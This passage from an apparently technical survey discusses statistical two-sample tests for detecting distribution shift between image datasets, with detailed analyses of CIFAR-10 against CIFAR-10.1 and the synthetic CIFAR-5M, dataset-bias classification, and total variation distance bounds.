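If $N$ is the total number of held-out images, accuracy under the null hypothesis has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. The one-sided 5% threshold is therefore about

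$$0.5+1.645\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 2,000 held-out images, 1,000 from each set, the standard deviation is 1.12 percentage points and the threshold is 51.8%. A classifier whose true accuracy is 51% will often score below that. The table shows how often the test would reject:

| Held-out images | Threshold | Power if true accuracy is 51% | Power if true accuracy is 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
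| 2,000 | 51.8% | 23% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 64% | 99% |
| 20,000 | 50.6% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 50.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To detect a true accuracy of 51% four times out of five, the tester needs about 15,500 held-out images. An accuracy this close to chance can still reflect an obvious flaw. Suppose 2% of the candidate images have a black bar across them and the rest match the reference distribution. The best classifier labels images with a bar as candidates and all others as reference images. It gets every reference image right but only 2% of the candidates, so its accuracy is 51%.

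The test result also depends on the network's design and training. A network may score 50% because the datasets match, because it had too few training examples, or because its design is unsuited to detecting the difference. A larger held-out set fixes neither of the last two problems. The tester can try several networks, but has to choose between them using only the training part of the data.

Accuracy also discards the classifier's confidence, since a barely correct answer counts as much as a confident one. A variant compares the classifier's average score on the two sets. Liu and colleagues show that both versions are equivalent to MMD with particular kernels. MMD-D can use the same data more fully, because it learns features in training and then uses the test images to find where those features differ, while a classifier has to learn the whole decision rule from the training part.

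Classifier tests have an advantage for finding out how two sets differ, because the tester can look at the images that the classifier most confidently assigned to one set. Rabanser and colleagues did this after their tests found a difference between MNIST's original training and test sets. Many of the images they looked at were sixes. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and better centred.

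### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10.1 has become a common example for these tests. Recht and colleagues trained a network to distinguish it from CIFAR-10, and the network performed near chance. According to Liu and colleagues, this result did not reject the null hypothesis that the two datasets share a distribution.

Liu and colleagues used all 2,031 images in their copy of CIFAR-10.1. They fitted each method on 1,000 images from each dataset and tested it on another 1,031 from each. Averaged over ten repetitions, these were the rejection rates at the 5% level:

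| Test | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Smooth characteristic functions | 17.1% |
| MMD with a fitted Gaussian kernel | 31.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 45.2% |
| Classifier's average score | 52.9% |
| Mean embedding | 58.8% |
| MMD-D | 74.4% |

The mean embedding test compares the two sets' average similarity to a few chosen points, and the smooth characteristic function test compares the sets at a few chosen frequencies. All the rejection rates are well above the 5% expected under the null hypothesis. Still, a single run of MMD-D would have had about a one-in-four chance of missing the difference, and a single run with a Gaussian kernel would probably have missed it.

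The classifier result also helps explain the earlier failure to reject. With 2,062 held-out images, the test rejects when accuracy exceeds about 51.8%. A rejection rate of 45% suggests that the classifiers' true accuracy was around 51.7%, if it was similar in every repetition. The datasets can therefore differ even when a network does little better than chance at telling them apart.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues avoided fitting a kernel to the two datasets. They took a network that had already learned from ImageNet and used the cosine similarity of its features as the kernel. One version of the network had trained without labels, by learning to recognise altered copies of the same image, and another had trained with labels. The researchers drew 100 samples of each size and used 500 shuffles per test:

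| Images per set | Features learned without labels | Features learned with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.4% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| 200 | 70.2% | 30.5% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% |

With 500 images per set, the features learned without labels did better than MMD-D with 2,031. The comparison favours these features in one way, because their network had also learned from over a million ImageNet photographs. The paper lists Liu and colleagues' results under 2,000 images, but those tests used 1,031 per set after fitting, so the 1,000-image row is the closer comparison.

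The 100 repetitions are less informative for large samples, because a sample of 2,000 contains almost all of CIFAR-10.1 and each repetition therefore uses nearly the same candidate images. They show that the result does not depend on which CIFAR-10 images are chosen, but they cannot show what result a new collection of candidate images would give.

Santoro and Panaretos tried to get more power from ordinary kernels. MMD compares the average kernel features of two sets. Their kernel likelihood-ratio test (KLR) also compares how those features vary together, by treating each set as a Gaussian distribution in the kernel's feature space and measuring the relative entropy between the two. They drew 75 pairs of samples at each size and used 200 shuffles:

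| Images per set | KLR | Spectrally regularised MMD | MMD over several widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 21% | 17% | 7% |
| 500 | 29% | 19% | 11% |
| 750 | 61% | 51% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 78% | 29% |

Spectrally regularised MMD gives more weight to directions in which the features vary little. KLR's lead over it is within sampling error, at least at 1,000 images, but both clearly beat MMD over several kernel widths. KLR also rejected the null hypothesis more often with 1,000 images per set than MMD-D did with about twice as many, although the two papers drew their samples differently.

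When both samples came from CIFAR-10, KLR rejected between 3% and 7% of the time. This false-alarm rate is worth checking because the test combines seven regularisation settings with six kernel widths. A Bonferroni correction for 42 combinations requires a p-value of about 0.0012, but 200 shuffles cannot produce a valid p-value below 0.005, and an exact correction would need at least 839. The measured rates suggest that having too few shuffles did little harm here, probably because the 42 tests tend to give similar results.

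These results leave little doubt that the images in CIFAR-10.1 differ from those in CIFAR-10. They do not show that this difference caused the drop in accuracy, although Guille-Escuret and colleagues think it is probably the main cause. With enough images, a test can also detect a harmless difference. Rabanser and colleagues compared photographs of the same objects taken from opposite sides. Their tests detected the change of angle, but it did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

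These tests also use only the images, so a candidate dataset whose images match the original distribution would pass even if many of its labels were wrong. A tester has to check the labels separately.

### Errors of procedure

If someone tests ten independent kernels at the 5% level and reports the smallest p-value, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%, because $1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each kernel to 0.5%, which brings the overall rate back to about 5%. The same problem arises when someone repeats a learned test with new random splits until one rejects. Conversely, someone who wants a candidate dataset to pass could choose a weak test, such as MMD over several widths with 250 images, which missed the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 93% of the time. Choosing the test and the sample size before looking at the results prevents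 both kinds of selection.

**Dependent images.** Shuffling individual images assumes that they are independent, but near-duplicates, frames from one video and digits by one writer are not. If every image in a classifier's held-out set of 2,000 has an exact duplicate in that set, only 1,000 images are independent, and the accuracy threshold of 51.8% gives false alarms 12% of the time instead of 5%. With groups of ten identical images, the rate is 30%.

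Duplicates across the training and held-out parts are more harmful. The classifier can memorise which dataset a photograph came from and label its duplicate correctly, even if both datasets have the same distribution. To prevent this, the tester can keep each group of related images in the same part and shuffle whole groups.

A rejection can be hard to interpret when images are related, as in MNIST. Rabanser and colleagues compared the sixes in its training and test sets and found a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$, far below the threshold of $6.3\times10^{-5}$ corrected for testing 784 pixels. That p-value assumes independent digits, but MNIST has many digits by each writer. The rejection still shows that the training and test sets are not two independent random samples from one distribution, but it can't distinguish a difference in the population of writers from chance in which writers ended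 up in each set.

A test may reject the hypothesis that two datasets share a distribution just because their class proportions differ, for example if one has more ships. Liu and colleagues did not use the balanced version of CIFAR-10.1, so its shortage of ships could have contributed to their result. The effect was probably small, since the tests in *Failing Loudly* were poor at detecting missing images of a class.

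To keep differences in class proportions from affecting the result, a tester can draw the same number of images per class from both datasets. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) does this before comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-5M using the New Physics Learning Machine, a test from particle physics. A tester who wants to keep all the images can instead shuffle them between the datasets only within each class, so that every shuffled set has the original proportions. Neither method tests the proportions themselves, so they need a separate check using the label counts.

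**Different resizing or compression.** Two collections of the same scenes can differ in every image if one team used a different file format or resizing software. A learned test may then reject with great confidence because of faint blur or compression marks, which gives no information about the content. Arnal and colleagues' blur experiment shows that some representations are highly sensitive to such changes while others are barely affected. This explanation is less likely for CIFAR-10.1, since both it and CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, where the photographs had already been shrunk.

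The best remedy is to start from the original files and process both datasets with the same code. When the originals are missing, the tester can run a control by passing half of the reference images through the candidate's processing steps and comparing them with the untouched half. If the test rejects, processing alone can produce a difference, so the test on the candidate is not reliable evidence about what the images show. A second control, with both halves untouched, should reject only about 5% of the time over many random splits. If it rejects much more often, either the test procedure is faulty or the images are not independent.

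## The case of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-5M

CIFAR-5M contains about six million synthetic images in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They come from an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, whereas CIFAR-10.1 consists of real photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10. CIFAR-5M is about 600 times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, so it would be useful as extra in-distribution data if its distribution matched that of CIFAR-10.

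### Why and how CIFAR-5M came about

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, wanted to compare two ways of training a network. In ordinary training, the network sees the same 50,000 images 100 times. In "ideal" training, every image is new, which takes 50,000 × 100, or five million, different images. CIFAR-10 has nowhere near that many, so they made their own:

1. They took six million images from a diffusion model, a generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. The model had learned from the CIFAR-10 training set. It doesn't take a class as input, so the images came without labels.
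2. They labelled the images with a BiT network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which is 98.5% accurate.
3. They set aside five million images for training and kept the rest for testing.

Networks trained in the two ways had similar test scores. Both kinds were trained and tested on CIFAR-5M, so the comparison required only a realistic task with enough images, not a match between CIFAR-5M and CIFAR-10. Nakkiran and colleagues write that CIFAR-5M's distribution is "of course not identical to CIFAR-10", but close enough for research.

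### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

To support the claim of closeness, they trained networks on 50,000 images from either dataset and tested them on both. The error rates are averages over five runs:

| Network | Trained on | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-5M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5M | 11.0% | 10.6% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 9.1% |
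| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-5M | 8.8% | 9.7% |

The ResNet-18 results are the simplest to follow:

- **CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10, 5.0%:** This is the baseline, with real images on both sides.
- **CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-5M, 9.6%:** The same network makes almost twice as many errors on the synthetic images. The gap of 4.6 points is far too large for chance, since the standard error for 10,000 test images is about 0.2 points.
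- **CIFAR-5M to CIFAR-10, 11.0%:** A network trained on synthetic images makes more than twice as many errors on real images as one trained on real images.
- **CIFAR-5M to CIFAR-5M, 10.6%:** This network also does worse on CIFAR-5M than the network trained on CIFAR-10 does.

The last result is surprising because the network trained on CIFAR-5M has no advantage on synthetic images. It should have one if those images differ from real ones only in appearance, so a network apparently learns less from 50,000 CIFAR-5M images than from 50,000 real ones. Wrong labels or a lack of variety could be the reason. The network trained on CIFAR-10 may also benefit from having the same training data as BiT, which labelled the CIFAR-5M images.

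The result of an accuracy check depends on which network you test. The ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 shows a clear mismatch between the two datasets. The one trained on CIFAR-5M has error rates of 11.0% and 10.6% on them, a difference that could be due to chance, so anyone who tested only that network might conclude that the datasets match.

### Wrong labels, ambiguous images and shift

Three things could explain the extra errors on CIFAR-5M, and the table can't fully separate them.

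**Wrong labels.** Suppose a network has a true error rate $e$, a share $\eta$ of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the measured accuracy is

$$(1-e)(1-\eta)+\frac{e\,\eta}{9}.$$

BiT gets 1.5% of CIFAR-10 test images wrong. With $\eta=1.5\%$ and $e=5\%$, the measured error would be 6.4%, so label noise at that rate accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.6 extra points. BiT would have to mislabel about 4.9% of the synthetic images for label noise to account for all of them. This is possible because BiT learned from real photographs and may be less reliable on generated ones.

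**Ambiguous images.** A generator can produce an animal halfway between a cat and a dog. BiT still has to choose a label, and another good classifier may choose differently. If both choose at random between the two classes, they disagree half the time. If about 10% of the dataset were images like this, the error rate would rise by 4.5 points.

Some images may be clear and correctly labelled but still differ from real photographs in ways that mislead a network trained on CIFAR-10, which would be a distribution shift.

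The Wide ResNet result is weak evidence that the first two explanations aren't enough in this simple form. When fitted to the ResNet-18, either one predicts an error of about 7.9% for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-5M, but the measured error is 9.1%. The Wide ResNet beat the ResNet-18 by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.5 on CIFAR-5M. Shift could explain this if skill on real photographs only partly carries over to synthetic images. So could a mixture in which most synthetic images are easier than real ones, but about 8% have labels that no good classifier would predict. Two networks are too few to decide between these explanations. Relabelling a random sample of CIFAR-5M could settle much of the question.

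A later experiment suggests that any shift in what the classes look like is small. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) trained a ResNet-18 on one million images from a diffusion model of the same type. Its error on the CIFAR-10 test set was 5.2%, close to the 5.0% from training on 50,000 real images. A different network, with 99.0% accuracy, labelled the generated images, so the number of images is not the only change from the earlier experiment. Still, more images can average out random label errors and add variety, but they can't correct consistent errors in how the generator draws a class such as cats.

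The same experiment shows that the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) can be misleading. Another generator, StyleGAN, had a slightly better FID than the diffusion model (2.92 compared with 3.17), but a network trained on StyleGAN's images reached only 91.2% accuracy.

### The New Physics Learning Machine

*AutoSciDACT* uses a two-sample test to compare CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-5M and with CIFAR-10.1. The researchers first reduced each image to four numbers. To do this, they froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a few new layers on top of it with the CIFAR-10 training images. This training moves images of the same class closer together in the four-dimensional space and images of different classes farther apart.

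They then applied the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), which particle physicists developed to look for small unexpected signals in collision data. It compares a reference sample $R$ with a test sample $D$ by fitting a function $f(x)$, which estimates the logarithm of how much more common a point $x$ is in the test distribution than in the reference distribution. The function is a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels. The test statistic is

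$$t=2\left[\sum_{x\in D} f(x)-\frac{|D|}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\big(e^{f(x)}-1\big)\right].$$

If the fit finds no difference, $f$ is zero everywhere and $t$ is zero. Suppose one region contains 10% of the reference images. A test sample of 1,500 images should have about 150 there. If it has 180, the best simple fit sets $f$ to $\log(180/150)$ inside the region and $\log(1320/1350)$ outside it, which gives $t\approx 6.3$.

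To compare $t$ with the values that chance alone produces, the researchers ran 500 "pseudo-experiments" for each comparison, at each of six kernel widths:

| Comparison | Reference sample | Test sample |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 8,500 CIFAR-10 test images | The other 1,500 CIFAR-10 test images |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 8,500 CIFAR-10 test images | 1,500 CIFAR-10.1 images |
| CIFAR-5M | 8,500 CIFAR-10 test images | 1,500 CIFAR-5M images |

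The CIFAR-5M images came from a random selection of 100,000 with the same class proportions as CIFAR-10. At the best kernel widths, CIFAR-5M differed from CIFAR-10 by about 2.3 sigma. CIFAR-10.1 differed by 2.2 sigma at the narrowest width and by more than 10 sigma at the other widths.

### What 2.3 sigma means

A result of 2.3 sigma corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.011. This is enough to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-5M share a distribution, though it is weak by the five-sigma standard physicists usually require to claim a discovery. However, 2.3 is the largest value from tests with six kernel widths. A Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value to about 0.06, though this is probably too strict because the six tests overlap.

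The figure of more than 10 sigma for CIFAR-10.1 is also imprecise. With 500 pseudo-experiments, the smallest p-value that can be counted directly is 1/500, or 2.88 sigma. Higher sigma values come from fitting a smooth curve to the 500 chance results and extending it. CIFAR-10.1 is clearly different, but 500 pseudo-experiments are too few to tell 8 sigma from 12.

Sigma also measures evidence, not distance, so it grows with the sample size. In a simple comparison of two means, it grows with the square root of $mn/(m+n)$, where $m$ and $n$ are the sample sizes. With 8,500 and 1,500 images, $mn/(m+n)$ is 1,275. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 100,000 from CIFAR-5M, it would be about 9,100, and a 2.3 sigma difference would become about 6 sigma.

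#### An embedding that learned only classes

The four numbers describe how an image relates to the ten classes. The new layers are not trained to keep traces of the generator, such as odd textures or unnatural noise, so the test could miss a flaw that appears in every synthetic image. *AutoSciDACT* suggests using the method to judge image generators, but with this embedding a generator could do well just by producing recognisable cats and trucks.

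The embedding may also exaggerate the contrast with CIFAR-10.1. Those images are harder to classify than the originals, so many probably fall between the class clusters, where this embedding is most sensitive.

CIFAR-10.1 is much easier to detect than CIFAR-5M, even though the two sets reduce accuracy by similar amounts. A Wide ResNet-28-10 lost 6.2 points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, and one trained by Nakkiran and colleagues lost 5.9 points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-5M. One possible explanation is that more of the extra errors on CIFAR-5M come from problems with its labels, which the two-sample test ignores. Another is that four numbers from a mostly frozen network are too crude to capture the ambiguous images.

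#### One pool of 10,000 images

Every comparison draws its reference sample from the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The "no difference" runs split this pool in different ways, so they show how much $t$ varies from split to split. But if the pool happens to have slightly too many dark photographs, for example, that imbalance affects all 500 comparisons with CIFAR-5M, and repeating them doesn't average it out.

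The effect is probably modest. For a comparison of means, the pool's sampling error accounts for about 13% of the variance expected by chance (1,275/10,000). That can't produce a 10-sigma result, but it makes a borderline one like 2.3 sigma less certain. The best control would be a fresh set of real images from the reference distribution, but nobody has one.

*AutoSciDACT* also describes CIFAR-5M as nearly indistinguishable from CIFAR-10 to a pretrained classifier, citing Nakkiran and colleagues. This claim goes further than their results. They used the pretrained classifier to label the CIFAR-5M images, not to tell the datasets apart, and the networks they trained on real images made two to three times as many errors on CIFAR-5M as on CIFAR-10.

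### Classifiers that separate real from generated images

A network trained specifically to recognise generated images has no trouble with them. Sehwag and colleagues trained classifiers to tell CIFAR-10 images from the output of several generators, then tested them on 10,000 held-out images of each kind:

| Classifier | Diffusion model | StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 59.1% | 94.3% |
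| Four-layer network | 97.0% | 99.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 98.3% | 99.9% |

Their largest pool of diffusion images included the six million from CIFAR-5M and nine million they generated, so these results cover images of the same kind as CIFAR-5M's, not CIFAR-5M alone. An accuracy of 98.3% on 20,000 held-out images leaves no real doubt that the distributions differ. The small figure from *AutoSciDACT* therefore reflects the information its embedding keeps and its smaller samples.

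The differences are faint, though. Sehwag and colleagues repeated the test while an adversary slightly altered every image to fool the classifier. They trained each classifier to withstand these changes and plotted its accuracy against the size of the changes. With the diffusion images, accuracy fell to nearly 50% after very small changes. The area between the curve and the 50% line was 0.06 for the diffusion model, 0.32 for StyleGAN and between 1.09 and 1.55 for five other generators. The classifier's success on the unaltered diffusion images must therefore depend on details that a slight change to the pixels can hide.

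Bird and Lotfi (2023), in *CIFAKE*, used a different kind of generator, the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. They prompted it for photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with variations such as "sleeping" for cats and "fire" for trucks. They generated 60,000 images at 512 × 512 pixels and shrank them to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32. Small convolutional networks distinguished these from real CIFAR-10 images with about 93% accuracy. Heat maps showed that small flaws in the background mostly influenced the classification, rather than the object itself.

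Even a network with two layers of 16 filters reached 91.5% accuracy at telling CIFAKE's generated images from real ones, whereas a similarly small network reached only 59.1% on images from the diffusion model behind CIFAR-5M. The comparison is rough because the training procedures differed, but the gap makes sense. Stable Diffusion, which generated the CIFAKE images, learned from other photographs, and its images were resized differently. The generator behind CIFAR-5M learned directly from CIFAR-10's small images, including their blur and compression marks.

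All of these classifiers trained on generated images. An ordinary OOD detector does not, and may do much worse. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors that learn from a single CIFAR-10 class and must flag everything else. The anomalies were images from a diffusion model whose training was stopped early, so that its output was close to the real class but not quite right. Ten existing methods had AUROCs between 52.0% and 87.4% on these images. One of them, PANDA, scored 96.2% when the anomalies were the other CIFAR-10 classes, but only 57.7% on the generated images. The paper's own method reached 96.4%, but it trains on images from the same kind of generator, which gives it a large advantage.

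### In-distribution or near-OOD

Mirzae and colleagues treat generated images as near anomalies, while *AutoSciDACT* used them as in-distribution data. It added 100,000 CIFAR-5M images to the CIFAR-10 test set for an experiment where the task was to detect a small number of images from a held-out class.

The generator's quality matters for this choice. Mirzae and colleagues got their best results by training the detector on generated images with an FID between 30 and 50. When the generator improved to an FID below 20, the detector's AUROC on similar CIFAR-100 classes fell from 90.0% to 68.2%, plausibly because the detector was now learning to reject images that were practically normal. The diffusion model that Sehwag and colleagues tested has an FID of 3.17, far below that level.

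Nobody seems to have published an OOD detection result on CIFAR-5M. Recent papers, including Park and colleagues (2026) and *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), mostly use the same six OOD sets for CIFAR-10 as OpenOOD v1.5. CIFAR-5M has no new classes and its covariate shift is hard to see, so it doesn't fit the usual split into near-OOD and far-OOD by semantic and covariate shift, which *AOE* (2026) still uses.

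With CIFAR-100 or SVHN, a detector that flags most of the images is usually right. With CIFAR-5M, the correct response depends on what the detector is for:

| Purpose of the detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-5M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject objects outside the ten classes | Flag | Flag | Accept |
| Reject images the classifier would get wrong | Flag | Flag | Flag up to about one in ten |
| Reject generated images | Accept | Accept | Flag |
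| Reject anything from another distribution | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The first row uses the loose sense of "in-distribution" and the last row uses the strict sense. An AUROC of 0.98 on CIFAR-5M would be excellent for a detector of fake images. For a detector of unknown objects, it would mean that the detector rejects almost every synthetic cat and truck because of faint marks unrelated to the object.

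Suppose a detector uses a confidence score such as MSP, and 10% of CIFAR-5M images are so ambiguous that they score below every real test image. If the scores of the rest have the same distribution as those of real images, the AUROC would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the FPR@95 would be 85.5%. These would be terrible results on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-5M they could mean that the detector is working well, because it accepts the clear images and ranks the doubtful ones last.

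### Images that descend from the training set

Unlike CIFAR-100 and SVHN, CIFAR-5M was made with models trained on the same 50,000 images as CIFAR-10 classifiers. One model generated the images and another labelled them. The synthetic images may therefore be closer to the training set than new photographs from the reference distribution would be.

In the extreme case, the generator would reproduce some training images almost exactly. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training image would then rank these copies as more in-distribution than real test images. This pushes the AUROC below 0.5, while ambiguous images push it above. If a share $q$ of the synthetic images score below all real test images, a share $c$ score above all of them, and the rest score like real images, then

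$$\text{AUROC}=0.5+\frac{q-c}{2}.$$

If 10% of the synthetic images score at each end of the range, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as for two identical distributions, even though a fifth of the synthetic images are abnormal. Plotting the two sets of scores would show the synthetic images piling up at both ends.

The shared origin also limits how much new information six million images can contain. Suppose 20% of ships in the reference distribution have sails. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of ships, so the share of them with sails will typically be off by about 0.6 percentage points. A generator that copies this share perfectly also copies the error. A researcher could use 600,000 synthetic ships to measure the generator's share to within about 0.05 points, but the result would still typically be about 0.6 points from the true figure. If a rare type of ship is missing from the training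 images, the generator is unlikely to produce it.

Researchers could check whether the synthetic images are too close to the training images by measuring the distance from each one to its nearest training image, then doing the same for the CIFAR-10 test images. If the synthetic images are consistently closer, they differ from fresh data. Sehwag and colleagues report an average pixel distance of 9.34 between the diffusion images and their nearest real images, but no figure for fresh photographs. Without that baseline, 9.34 could indicate copying, ordinary variation or images that are too far away. The CIFAR-10 test set also contains near-duplicates of training images, which would have to be removed before it could serve as the baseline.

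## Deciding whether a candidate dataset is close enough

A candidate dataset does not necessarily match the reference test set just because a classifier is only slightly less accurate on it and a two-sample test does not reject the hypothesis that the two share a distribution. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) gives two reasons. The test may have failed to reject because it lacked power, and with enough data a test will reject almost any pair of datasets, since two real distributions are hardly ever exactly equal.

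The result of a significance test comparing accuracy on two distributions can change with the sample size, even when the distributions stay the same. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 93.0% on one distribution and 92.9% on another, a difference few people would care about. With 10,000 test images from each, a test at the 5% level detects the difference about 6% of the time. With ten million from each, it almost always does.

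### How easily networks tell datasets apart

In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced a task called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier identifies which dataset an image came from. Simple classifiers did this well, and researchers spent much of the next decade building larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three of these: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (images with captions from across the internet) and DataComp (images with text from a public archive of web pages). They trained a network on a million images from each dataset and tested it on 10,000 held-out images from each. It identified the right dataset 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

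Other choices of datasets gave similar results. Six collections can form 20 groups of three, and accuracy was above 80% for 16 of those groups. The lowest accuracy was 62.8%.

Liu and He ran several controls:

- **Random subsets:** They split YFCC at random into three "datasets". A network could memorise which training image belonged where, but its accuracy on held-out images was about 33%.
- **A tiny network:** A model with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%.
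- **Degraded images:** Noise, blur or changed colours left accuracy at 75% or more. Shrinking every image to 32 × 32 pixels lowered it to 68.4%.
- **People:** Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

The random subsets show that the method doesn't invent differences. The other controls are harder to interpret, and later work disagrees about which cues the networks use. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a new classifier each time:

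| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Object outlines | 73.2% |
| A map of object classes | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |

Captions contain no pixels, so the datasets must differ in content. According to Zeng and colleagues, YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has many digital graphics.

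Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, think that most of the accuracy comes from traces of the images' original sizes. The three collections have different typical image sizes, and resizing everything to 224 × 224 pixels leaves these traces behind. They generated textures that show no objects and gave them to three trained networks. When the textures started at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank all the real images to 112 × 112 before enlarging them again, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Shrinking also removes detail from the pictures, though, which could account for some of that fall.

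Their estimate of what remains is less convincing. They took features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and sorted the images into three clusters, which matched the datasets only 47.0% of the time. But clusters follow the largest differences between images, which may have nothing to do with the source. Suppose two datasets each contain half portraits and half product photographs, and the portraits are all outdoors in one and all indoors in the other. Two clusters would probably separate portraits from products and match the datasets 50% of the time, while a classifier that recognised the settings would reach 75%. Saleknia and Sabokrou's own results support this. A linear classifier trained with dataset labels on the same DINOv2 features reached 66.9%, close to the caption results. Content alone therefore seems to identify the source of roughly two images in three, and image size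 probably accounts for much of the rest.

For someone checking a candidate dataset, high accuracy on this task proves a difference but leaves its importance open.

### Why the checks give only a lower bound

The total variation distance puts a size on the difference. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities of distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx .$$

The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Michel and Näf (2020) describe it in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* as the share of probability one would have to move to turn $P$ into $Q$. It is also the largest difference between any event's probability under $P$ and its probability under $Q$.

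The distance has a simple link to classifiers. Given equal numbers of images from both sources, the best possible classifier assigns each image to the source with the higher density there, so its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int \max\big(p(x),q(x)\big)\,dx=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P,Q).$$

An accuracy of 51% from the best possible classifier therefore means a total variation distance of 2%. That distance could come from an obvious flaw in 2% of the candidate images, like the black bars in the earlier example, or from a faint change in all of them. For example, shifting the mean of one normally distributed feature by 0.05 standard deviations gives the same 51%.

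Nobody knows whether a trained network is the best possible classifier. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, point out that any less accurate classifier gives only a lower bound on the distance, which is too low by twice the gap between its accuracy and the best possible accuracy. So if a trained network reaches 51% accuracy, the distance is at least 2%, but it could be 90%.

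Results from earlier sections, converted in this way and ignoring sampling error, show how loose the bound can be:

| Comparison | Measured result | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and diffusion images | A two-layer network separates them with 59.1% accuracy | At least 18% |
| CIFAR-10 and diffusion images | A ResNet-18 separates them with 98.3% accuracy | At least 97% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-5M | A ResNet-18's error rises from 5.0% to 9.6% | At least 4.6% |
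| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | A detector accepts 95% of one and 45% of the other | At least 50% |

The first two rows compare the same two kinds of image. The last two use the fact that the probability of any event, such as "the classifier is wrong" or "the detector accepts the image", differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. The CIFAR-5M bound covers images and labels together, so wrong labels count towards it.

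Reducing images to a few features, as *AutoSciDACT* did, can hide a difference between two datasets but cannot create one. Michel and Näf state this as an inequality in which the distance between the features is at most the distance between the images. Liu and colleagues warn that features taken from another task work only if they happen to capture the relevant difference.

#### Allowing for sampling error

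Michel and Näf also show how to subtract the part of a result that could be luck. Let $\hat A_0$ and $\hat A_1$ be the classifier's accuracy on $m$ held-out reference images and $n$ held-out candidate images. With 95% confidence in large samples, the total variation distance is at least

$$\hat A_0+\hat A_1-1-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat A_0(1-\hat A_0)}{m}+\frac{\hat A_1(1-\hat A_1)}{n}}.$$

If both accuracies are 51% with 10,000 images from each source, the bound is 0.8%. With 1,000 images from each, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

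A classifier normally assigns an image to the candidate dataset if it gives that source a probability above 0.5, but this cut-off can waste information. In one of Michel and Näf's simulations, 1% of the candidate points came from a clearly different distribution and the rest matched the reference. With 10,000 points from each source, the p-value was 0.65 at a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.0009 at a cut-off of 0.7. The higher cut-off removed thousands of ordinary points that the classifier classified no better than chance, leaving 75 candidate points and only 13 reference points above it. A tester who tries many cut-offs has to correct for choosing among them, and Michel and Näf provide a version of the bound that does so.

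#### No sample can supply the upper bound

More data and better networks raise the lower bound, but without further assumptions they can't show that the true distance is small. For example, a candidate dataset might consist of random picks from a store of a trillion photographs, all taken from the reference distribution. If the reference distribution is so varied that no picture ever occurs twice, the total variation distance between the store and the reference distribution is 1, the maximum, because the store covers practically none of the possible pictures. Yet a sample of 10,000 picks will almost certainly contain no repeats, so it will look exactly like fresh data.

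The difference would be harmless for nearly any purpose, so a tester can certify a chosen measurement instead of the images as a whole.

### Equivalence testing

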